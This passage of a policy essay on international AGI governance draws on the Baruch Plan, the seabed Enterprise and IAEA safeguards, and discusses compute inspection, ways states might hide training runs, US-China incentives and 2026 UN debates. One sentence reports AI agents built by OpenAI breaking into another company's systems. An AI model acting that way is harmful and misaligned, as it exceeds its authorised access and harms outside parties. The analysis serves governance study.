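But some differences make AGI harder to hand over. In 1946 the American government owned the atomic plants, whereas companies own frontier AI and already earn money from it. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra atomic weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, while there is no obvious level at which better AI stops being useful. A country behind in AI may therefore doubt it will ever have enough, and one that is ahead has more reason to keep going.

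The consultants made technical mistakes that should worry anyone who wants to base an AGI authority on control of chips. They thought usable uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for one body to control. They also overrated denatured fuel, which does not reliably prevent a country from making a bomb. Better algorithms would create a similar problem for an AGI authority by reducing the need for chips. The authority's treaty should specify what happens if the resource it controls stops being scarce.

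### The seabed Enterprise

Deep-sea mining is a test with much lower stakes. Parts of the ocean floor are covered with lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Malta's UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed making the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. Many developing countries wanted an international body to do all the mining, while industrial countries wanted that body only to license companies.

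As a compromise, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority that would both license miners and own a mining company, the Enterprise. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had supported this arrangement in 1976. A company applying for a licence had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

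The Enterprise would have started with no money and no technology, so the Convention required others to supply both. Under Annex IV, member states would lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its debts for the other half. Each state's share of the loans and guarantees would match its share of the UN budget. The American share was then 25 per cent, so for a mine costing $1 billion, the United States would have lent about $125 million and guaranteed about $125 million of debt.

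Annex III required a mining company to promise to sell the Enterprise the equipment and know-how it used on the seabed, on fair commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not get anything as good on the open market. The company would then face a competitor with the same methods, cheap government loans and a possible exemption from the Authority's fees for up to ten years.

President Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology, to limits on how much metal miners could produce, and to voting rules that he thought gave the United States too little influence. Amendments to the mining system could also have bound the United States without the Senate's consent. He did not want the Convention to set undesirable precedents for other international organisations.

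On 30 April 1982 the negotiating conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and announced in July that it would not sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. American companies did not need the Convention because a 1980 American law let the government license them to mine the international seabed.

### How the 1994 agreement weakened it

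The Convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect. It received the sixtieth in November 1993, but nearly all had come from developing countries, which had neither the money nor the technology to start the Enterprise. Industrial countries were by then negotiating new terms, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that changed the mining rules before anyone had used them.

| | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
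|---|---|---|
| Money for the first mine | Member states provide loans and guarantees | Member states have no duty to fund it |
| Technology | Miners must sell it if the Enterprise cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market or finds a partner |
| First operations | The Enterprise can run its own mine | The Enterprise must begin with joint ventures |
| Output | Production limits protect mines on land | These limits no longer apply |
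| Later changes to the mining system | Three-quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | This procedure no longer applies |

The agreement also divided the Authority's 36-member Council into groups, including the main consumers of the metals and the main investors in seabed mining. A majority of either group can block most important decisions. The agreement reserved a seat for the country with the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States.

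These concessions persuaded Germany, Japan, Britain and other industrial countries to join. The United States signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention, so the country is not a party to either.

The Enterprise still existed only on paper in 2025. The Authority's secretariat performed the Enterprise's few duties, and the members had not finished the rules for commercial mining. A Canadian company proposed a joint venture in 2012 and Poland showed interest in one in 2018, but neither led to a mine. Some of the sites set aside for the Enterprise and developing countries had gone to private companies. For example, the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, on several of them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, and within a week the company's American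 subsidiary applied to mine without the Authority's permission.

### Asking the leader to give up its advantage

Large majorities supported both plans but could not make the countries that mattered take part. In 1946 the leading country offered to hand over its technology only as the last step, and the country that was behind would not accept staying behind until then. In 1982 the leading country refused to equip a competitor. A UN AGI project could face both objections at once, because China might refuse to freeze its programme while the United States was ahead, and American companies might refuse to hand their methods to a rival laboratory.

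The United States could also manage without either treaty, since it could keep making bombs after 1946 and license its own miners after 1982. Fairness alone would not have changed this, and neither proposal offered the United States enough to make joining the better choice. Intelsat did better because it was useful to the United States from the beginning and tied the country's votes to what it paid.

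Weakening the institution does not guarantee success either. Developing countries gave up most of what made the Enterprise valuable, and the United States still did not ratify. The founders of an AGI project should therefore make any concession to a leading state expire if that state has not joined by a fixed date. They should also make the treaty take effect only when enough of the states with chips and money have ratified it, because sixty countries without such resources could not have started the Enterprise.

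The handover would have to happen in matched steps, so that neither side would be much worse off if the other stopped. The United States and China might begin by letting inspectors into one data centre each, then share safety research, and only later pool their compute. They would have to hand over model weights last, because nobody could undo that step. By then the leading country might have much more to lose from it than it has today.

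## What the IAEA does and how much of it could work for AI

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American atomic plan of 1946, argued that inspection would fail unless an international authority also owned the dangerous plants. The IAEA inspects plants it does not own, so its record is the best available evidence of what inspectors can find out and what happens when a government refuses to let them in.

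### From Eisenhower's speech to the Statute

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". By then the Baruch Plan had failed and the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Under Eisenhower's more modest plan, the nuclear powers would each give some uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would guard it and supply it for electricity, medicine and farming.

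Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes the policy as a grand bargain in which countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons work in return for peaceful nuclear technology. The United States could make this offer because it had a large technical lead, and it also hoped to contain Soviet influence. Hatz notes that the policy sped up the spread of weapons in some cases. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States.

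The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. To take effect, it needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency would therefore start with some of the countries that had nuclear technology, but none of them could block it alone.

The IAEA's Statute still includes Eisenhower's plan for a fuel store. Article IX lets members deposit nuclear material with the agency, which must spread its stocks so that no country or region holds too much. This role stayed small because countries that wanted fuel or reactors usually bought them directly from other governments and companies. The agency arranged a few small deals, such as the supply of three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor in 1959. Its fuel bank in Kazakhstan,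 which received its first delivery in 2019, can hold about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large power reactor.

The IAEA does not build weapons or run a reactor programme, and it uses its laboratories for jobs like analysing inspectors' samples. The part of the original plan closest to running a nuclear business was a store of nuclear fuel. It came to little because members could manage without it, as they later did without the Enterprise, the planned international seabed-mining company.

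### Seats on the board

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the IAEA's eight regions has no country among those ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice, the board fills 13 seats this way. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Regional quotas guarantee Latin America five of these 22 seats and Africa four.

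Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. Most questions are decided by a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. An AI agency could copy these rules almost unchanged. The United States and China would keep their seats for as long as they led in AI, but neither could block a finding against itself. Ranking the countries below them would be hard, because the Netherlands and Taiwan are essential to making AI chips but develop few leading models.

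### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the agency's Statute, they cover only its own projects and whatever else governments ask it to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 widened them by requiring every treaty member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that will hold it. Inspectors check that the building matches the design.
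2. Each plant keeps accounts. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they can measure.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone moved material between visits.
4. They return to count fuel assemblies, measure material, take samples and check the seals, sometimes at short notice.
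5. The agency's staff decide whether the evidence supports the state's declaration.
6. If inspectors find non-compliance, they report it to the director general, who must pass the report to the board. The board calls on the state to put things right.
7. The board reports the state to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also suspend the agency's help and ask for material back, but only the Security Council can order sanctions.

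The accounts never balance perfectly, because plants lose small amounts of material in pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, up to 80 kilograms could disappear without clear evidence of theft. A dishonest operator can also borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace fuel assemblies with dummies, so inspectors need seals and cameras as well as accounts.

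The agency judges whether a discrepancy matters using a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines it as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and its significant quantity is 25 kilograms of that isotope. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so smaller amounts could explode. The 80 kilograms in the example would be ten significant quantities.

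Inspectors use the significant quantity to determine how much material to look for, and the conversion time to help decide how often to look. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore try to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but can check low-enriched uranium much less often.

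These thresholds are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members already underfund it. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, wanted to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to about 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

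### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material accounted for. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider search powers, and its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings Iraq had not declared.

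The earlier inspectors had accurately counted what Iraq declared, but had little power to check whether the declaration was complete. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to fix this, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol must report more of their nuclear activity, including research and uranium mining that ordinary safeguards do not cover, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

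The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material. The agency needs a lot of evidence before it rules out secret work in a whole country, so the narrower conclusion does not mean that those states are hiding anything.

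The IAEA later assessed Iraq correctly under heavy pressure. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no nuclear weapons there, but the United States invaded anyway. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson cite the finding as proof of the agency's political independence.

### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors analysed samples and found that it had done so more than once. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for several years. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

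North Korea expelled the last inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA has since relied on satellite images and public information. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board in November 2026 that North Korea had started another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*. Satellite images can show this kind of construction, but they cannot measure how much uranium the plant is enriching.

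The current test is Iran, which the board first reported to the Security Council in 2006. The Council responded with demands and then sanctions. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day and the United States joined in, so the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

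Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, according to an IAEA report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. By early 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that had not been bombed but none of the three main sites that had, according to Grossi in JNS's *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff over enriched uranium cannot go on indefinitely*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

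On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council is unlikely to act because both have a veto there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met in October over their objections. Grossi told the Council that he had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants, but that this was no substitute for inspecting them, according to Fakti's *IAEA: Iran not restoring destroyed nuclear sites*.

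The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still could not verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran announced in June 2025. Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and asked the agency to protect what it learns.

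IAEA inspectors raised the alarm in North Korea and Iran, but could not make either government cooperate. The agency's worst failure of detection, in Iraq, happened because it inspected only the sites Iraq had declared. An AI agency would need the right to search for undeclared data centres from the start. It would also need to convince governments that its maps of data centres would not be used to choose targets for attack.

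### What an AI inspectorate would declare, count and inspect

An AI agency would probably have to inspect compute, because it is the most visible input to a frontier model. Each step of IAEA safeguards has a rough counterpart in compute inspection.

| Step | Nuclear material | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | All nuclear material and the design of each plant | AI chips, large data centres and planned training runs above a threshold |
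| Accounting | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Number and speed of chips, and the operations they perform |
| Seals and cameras | Containers and stores | Server racks, exits and monitoring devices |
| Inspection | Measurements, samples and checks for design changes | Chip counts, readings of power and network use, and searches for hidden rooms |
| Finding | Whether any material is missing or undeclared | Whether any chips or large training runs are missing from the declaration |
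| Report | Board of Governors | A similar board |
| Referral | Security Council | Security Council, or penalties set out in the treaty |

Some of this could begin immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. The paper describes tracking chips as more promising than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to their owners.

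Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The agency would have to start with the owners' declarations, and it couldn't check them against physical samples, as the IAEA did when plutonium samples exposed North Korea's false declaration. Inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, but smuggled chips might have passed through several countries after the recorded sale.

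*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking data centres against their designs, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. Inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Satellite and infrared images, equipment suppliers' records and whistleblowers could help find whole sites that a country had not declared. These methods support one another, since an infrared image might justify a visit but could not prove what a building was for.

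Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous monitoring of chip use, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It cites as precedents the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance and the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors stationed outside former missile factories could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the factories.

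### How long a forbidden training run would take

If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how long a run at that limit took would depend on how many chips the developer had, how fast they were and how much of their capacity it used.

Days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × 86,400)

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 40 per cent use. It needs 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. The table also shows larger clusters and is based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

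| Chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 1,400 |

The largest cluster would use about as much electricity as a big nuclear reactor generates, so it would be almost impossible to hide, but its owner could finish the forbidden run over a long weekend. Even on the middle cluster, the run could start and finish between two monthly inspections. A monthly inspector would have nine chances to catch the run on the smallest cluster, but would have to find the cluster first, and 14 megawatts is an ordinary amount of power for a data centre. Monthly visits may be enough for highly enriched uranium, but large clusters would need continuous monitoring.

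An inspector with power and network readings might notice that thousands of chips had been running at a steady high load for weeks and exchanging large amounts of data. This pattern would suggest a training run, since demand from ordinary users tends to rise and fall during the day. A developer could disguise the run by mixing it with other work, though this would slow it down. Inspectors could then ask for the training records and check that they were genuine by repeating a short stretch of the run on their own chips.

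The developer could also divide the run among ten sites with 10,000 chips each. If the connections between them were fast enough, the run would still finish in about 29 days, although no site would use more than 14 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that cheats would try this if a treaty banned large runs. A limit on the size of each data centre would therefore not be enough, and inspectors would have to add up the activity of all the sites.

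Adding up chip use would create the same problem as the plutonium accounts. A country with ten million of these chips, at 40 per cent use, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations a year. If inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of those operations, the missing amount would be enough for a dozen forbidden training runs. The agency would have to measure chip use very accurately in the countries with the most chips, or concentrate on activity that looked like training.

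### How better algorithms erode the threshold

Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would MAGIC's. The table shows what a developer would need to match the original 10²⁶-operation model if the number of operations required fell by half each year.

| Years after the treaty | Operations needed | Days on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 | 10,000 |
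| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 145 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 72 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 36 | 1,250 |

If nobody updated the treaty's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it would be eight times too high after three years. A cluster using less than 2 megawatts could then legally train a model that the treaty was supposed to prevent, because the run would stay far below the threshold. Critics of the IAEA have argued for decades that its significant quantities are also up to eight times too high.

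Faster chips would also let a developer finish a training run with fewer of them, so the agency would need to count operations as well as chips. A developer could train a model to just below the limit and then improve it with further training, so the treaty should count all the training that goes into a model, including the training of any earlier model it builds on.

### Copied weights and private owners

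If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, an inventory can reveal the theft because the store is 8 kilograms short. Counting chips or files will not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place. The IAEA's board can also ask for nuclear material back, but nobody could prove that a state had deleted its last copy of a model.

Supporters of chip controls reply that a thief would still need computers to run the model. This is a good answer if the thief is a government that wants millions of copies to run its economy or army, but much less reassuring if it is a small group that needs only a few copies to help design a biological weapon. An AI agency would have to check a laboratory's security before training began, because it could do little after the weights leaked.

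Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspecting AI companies than it looks. Backovsky and Bryson point out that the IAEA already audits private nuclear sites as well as public ones. Governments agree to the audits, then pass laws that require companies to admit inspectors. An AI treaty could work the same way.

AI companies would have more reason than nuclear companies to worry about their secrets. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, but even if a reactor design leaked, a rival would still have to build the reactor, whereas a rival that got a frontier model's weights from an inspector would have the model itself. For routine checks, an AI agency could therefore measure power, heat and network traffic without looking at the weights. Inspectors would learn less from these measurements about what the company was training, so they would still need a right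 to closer access when the readings looked suspicious.

### Civilian uses and the missing danger line

Critics also say the nuclear comparison fails because AI has too many ordinary uses. Backovsky and Bryson answer that nuclear technology has ordinary uses too, in medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, and that computing is a physical process that needs space and energy. Both points are correct, but AI is used on a much larger scale. The world has fewer than 500 working power reactors, whereas more than a billion people use AI, and the chips that serve them can also train new models.

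The agency could ignore small users and inspect only large clusters. The 2025 draft treaty also suggests restricting the numerical precision of some chips. AI training mostly uses less precise arithmetic than scientific simulation, so a data centre that models the weather could give up low-precision arithmetic without much loss. The restriction would not help inspectors tell AI training from ordinary AI services, which use similar arithmetic.

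Hatz's main objection is that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Nobody knows how many computing operations it takes to make a dangerous AI, and the answer depends on the algorithm, the data and what the user wants to do. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material is also an approximation, but physics limits how wrong it can be.

Hatz proposes "if-then commitments" instead. Developers could continue unless a test showed that a model had a dangerous capability that everyone had agreed on beforehand, in which case they would have to add safeguards or stop. This would target the danger more directly than a compute limit does, but tests can miss things, which is also the main weakness of audits. A treaty could use both. Inspectors would watch training runs above a compute threshold, and what the developer could do next would depend on the results of capability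 tests.

### Inspecting the countries that are ahead

The IAEA mostly checks countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, accept safeguards under voluntary agreements. These agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards, and the agency's 2024 conclusions about them covered only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items.

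An AI agency with the same rules could inspect a country like Kenya thoroughly, but could inspect the United States only by invitation. That might stop new countries from developing frontier AI, but it would not restrain the two countries that already do. The bargain behind the IAEA, technology in exchange for inspections, would not persuade them either, because they do not need an agency to give them the technology.

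The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent for the United States and China. Each side let the other's inspectors watch a former missile factory because it wanted the same access in return. The inspections lasted 13 years, though the treaty itself collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres in the same way, an international agency could take part so that other countries would not have to rely on the two governments' word.

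The agency's board could then report a violation by either country, but the Security Council could not punish it because both countries have a veto. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for granting access to inspectors. If one side missed it, the other could immediately suspend its own limits on training without a Council vote. This would be dangerous because it could restart the race, but each government would know in advance the penalty for refusing an inspection.

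## Why the leading states and companies have not handed over AGI development

The American and Chinese governments control whether inspectors can enter their data centres, and an international project can take over AGI development only if they and their companies give it up, which they have not done. Doubt that AGI is dangerous explains only part of this, because a government can believe that AGI might be catastrophic and still expect to do better by building it alone.

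### When a leading country would join

Imagine a government that has to choose between letting its own companies continue to compete and merging their work into a joint project. It should join only if

sJ − r₁L > pV − r₂L

The left side is the value of joining, where J is the joint project's total gain and s is the country's share of it. The right side is the value of going alone, where V is the gain from building AGI first and keeping it, and p is the country's chance of doing so. L is the loss from a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of the system. The chance of that catastrophe is r₁ if the country joins and r₂ if it doesn't. Rearranging the formula gives how much the joint project would have to reduce the risk.

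r₂ − r₁ > (pV − sJ) ÷ L

Suppose that winning alone (V) and the joint gain (J) are both worth 100, that the country has a 60 per cent chance of winning alone and would get 30 per cent of the joint gain, and that a catastrophe would cost it 500. Before counting the risk of catastrophe, going alone is worth 60 and joining 30. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth 5, so joining makes sense only if it cuts the risk by more than 6 percentage points. The numbers are illustrative, but they show which beliefs matter. The table changes these beliefs one at a time.

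| What the government believes | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 6 |
| It has a 90 per cent chance of winning alone | 12 |
| It has a 30 per cent chance of winning alone | 0 |
| It would get half of the joint gain | 2 |
| A joint project would be slow and produce only half as much | 9 |
| A catastrophe would cost 200 | 15 |
| A catastrophe would cost 5,000 | 0.6 |

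A government that thinks a catastrophe would kill everyone might join for a very small improvement in safety, while a government that thinks it would be like a bad industrial accident would need a large improvement. Since no project can reduce the risk below zero, a government that puts the risk of going alone at 5 per cent would, under the original assumptions, refuse to join even a perfectly safe joint project.

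The formula leaves out the fear of losing. If a rival's victory would be a loss of 50 for the country, going alone is worth only 40, and the cut needed falls from 6 points to 2. But this assumes that the rival stops. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival joins, cheats and wins, joining is worth only 14, and the cut needed rises to 5.2 points. An American who fears losing to China therefore has a reason to want a joint project, but only if someone can check that China has stopped.

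### The American refusal

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" in AI and would keep its lead, and that whoever won the technology would win outright, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He also mocked warnings that AI could kill everyone. A week earlier he had called such warnings a hoax, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*.

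Anyone who held these beliefs would refuse to join a joint project. If their country has a big lead, it has a high chance of winning alone. If the winner takes all, it has little to gain from sharing, and if the risk is a hoax, a joint project has no risk to reduce. Politicians do not always say in public what they think in private, but an American negotiator would have to start from this position.

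Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council the next day that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He accepted international dialogue so long as it did not drift towards global governance. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, he also questioned whether an international body would be competent, saying that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. In terms of the formula, he doubts that r₁ would be lower than r₂.

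It is reasonable to worry that the UN doesn't currently understand frontier models well enough to be given power over them, since its Scientific Panel works from existing research and has no right to test unreleased models. But outsiders can't learn to understand these models without being allowed to examine them. This is a reason to give an international body more access and expertise before giving it any power, though the United States opposes even that step if it leads to a global regulator.

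Kratsios also argued from legitimacy, saying that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for them and that other governments should do the same for their own people. This is a fair defence of national democracy, but it does not help people affected by another country's AI.

The policy predates the summer's accidents. In February, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at a summit in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His position hardly changed between the two speeches, even though AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during that time.

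The Trump administration accepts some oversight, provided that Americans do it. Kratsios said the government had worked with frontier laboratories to test new models and had set up clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities, and Trump said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. A later president might take the risks more seriously, but would still have to explain to voters why the country should share its lead.

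### What China supports

China's position sounds much closer to UN control. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council on 23 September that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries to have a greater say, and governments to agree soon on a global framework. Fu said much the same about technology in general at a Council debate in November, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

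According to Xinhua, Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, but did not offer to place Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other Chinese laboratory under the UN. He also insisted that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes his demand that technology giants "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", which a Chinese company could satisfy by obeying Chinese law.

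Fu's phrase about common wealth recalls the "common heritage of mankind", the principle behind the International Seabed Authority and its mining company. Proposing an equivalent authority for AI would be a major change of policy for China, because it would have to specify what the authority could require of it.

China has instead promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Fu called it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. In summer 2026, President Xi Jinping presented a plan for global AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan included the new organisation, help for developing countries and support for the UN's own process. China briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations on the plan at the UN on 31 July, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The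 representatives welcomed the organisation and said they were ready to take part in the cooperation projects announced in Shanghai.

The organisation could give poorer countries training, technology and a place to discuss standards. Fu described it as an open platform for cooperation, which is very different from an authority that can tell a Chinese company to stop training a model. A government could join to gain access to Chinese AI without gaining any control over how Chinese laboratories develop it.

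China's security officials also have strong reasons to keep AI development under national control. Tiền Phong reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September for tighter government supervision of AI to protect political stability. He named American models as new threats to cybersecurity and warned that foreign intelligence services could use AI for large-scale espionage. His ministry is therefore unlikely to welcome international staff, some of them American, into DeepSeek's offices.

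China's warmer statements about the UN have at least two possible explanations. China is behind in computing power, so it may rate its chance of winning alone lower than the United States does, and by the formula it would need less persuading. Or Beijing may make these statements because they commit it to little, knowing that Washington will block any serious UN authority. Inviting China to open one large data centre to foreign inspectors, if the United States did the same, would help show which explanation is right.

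Even two willing governments might struggle to divide the gains. Suppose the Americans think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning alone and the Chinese think they have a 50 per cent chance. They cannot both be right, but each will negotiate based on its own estimate. The table keeps V and J at 100 and L at 500 for both countries.

| Cut in risk from joining (percentage points) | Smallest share the US would accept (%) | Smallest share China would accept (%) | Left for everyone else (%) |
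|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | Impossible |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

If joining did not reduce the risk, the two countries would together demand 120 per cent of the gain. If it cut the risk by 2 percentage points, they could agree, but the other 191 UN members would get nothing. A project that gives the rest of the world a substantial share is therefore possible only if both leading countries believe it would make them much safer. A negotiator for the other countries should spend at least as much effort presenting evidence of the danger as arguing for fairness.

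### What the companies and other members asked the Security Council for

France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting of 23 September on AI and international security. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of advanced AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war.

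Four experts spoke first: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face (which hosts open-source AI models), and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. The second column below draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and the text of Bengio's speech. The third column shows who would decide whether to train a new model if governments did exactly what each speaker asked.

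| Speaker | Main requests | Who would decide on training |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | The company |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to assess models and verify commitments, common safety tests, notice of serious incidents | The company |
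| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did, more open-source AI | The company |
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI, proof of safety before training and before release, liability insurance, shared incident reports | A licensing authority |

Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align and monitor them and keep them safe. He also said that OpenAI had slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The standards he asked for would help outsiders judge a company's evidence, but would not by themselves give anyone else the power to refuse to let the company build a system.

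Amodei expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses" in data centres within a year or two, perhaps less. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each system safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company. His proposals go further towards outside control than Altman's, because a government could use the verification he asked for to enforce a limit on training. Even so, he was asking governments to check Anthropic's work while Anthropic continued to develop AI itself.

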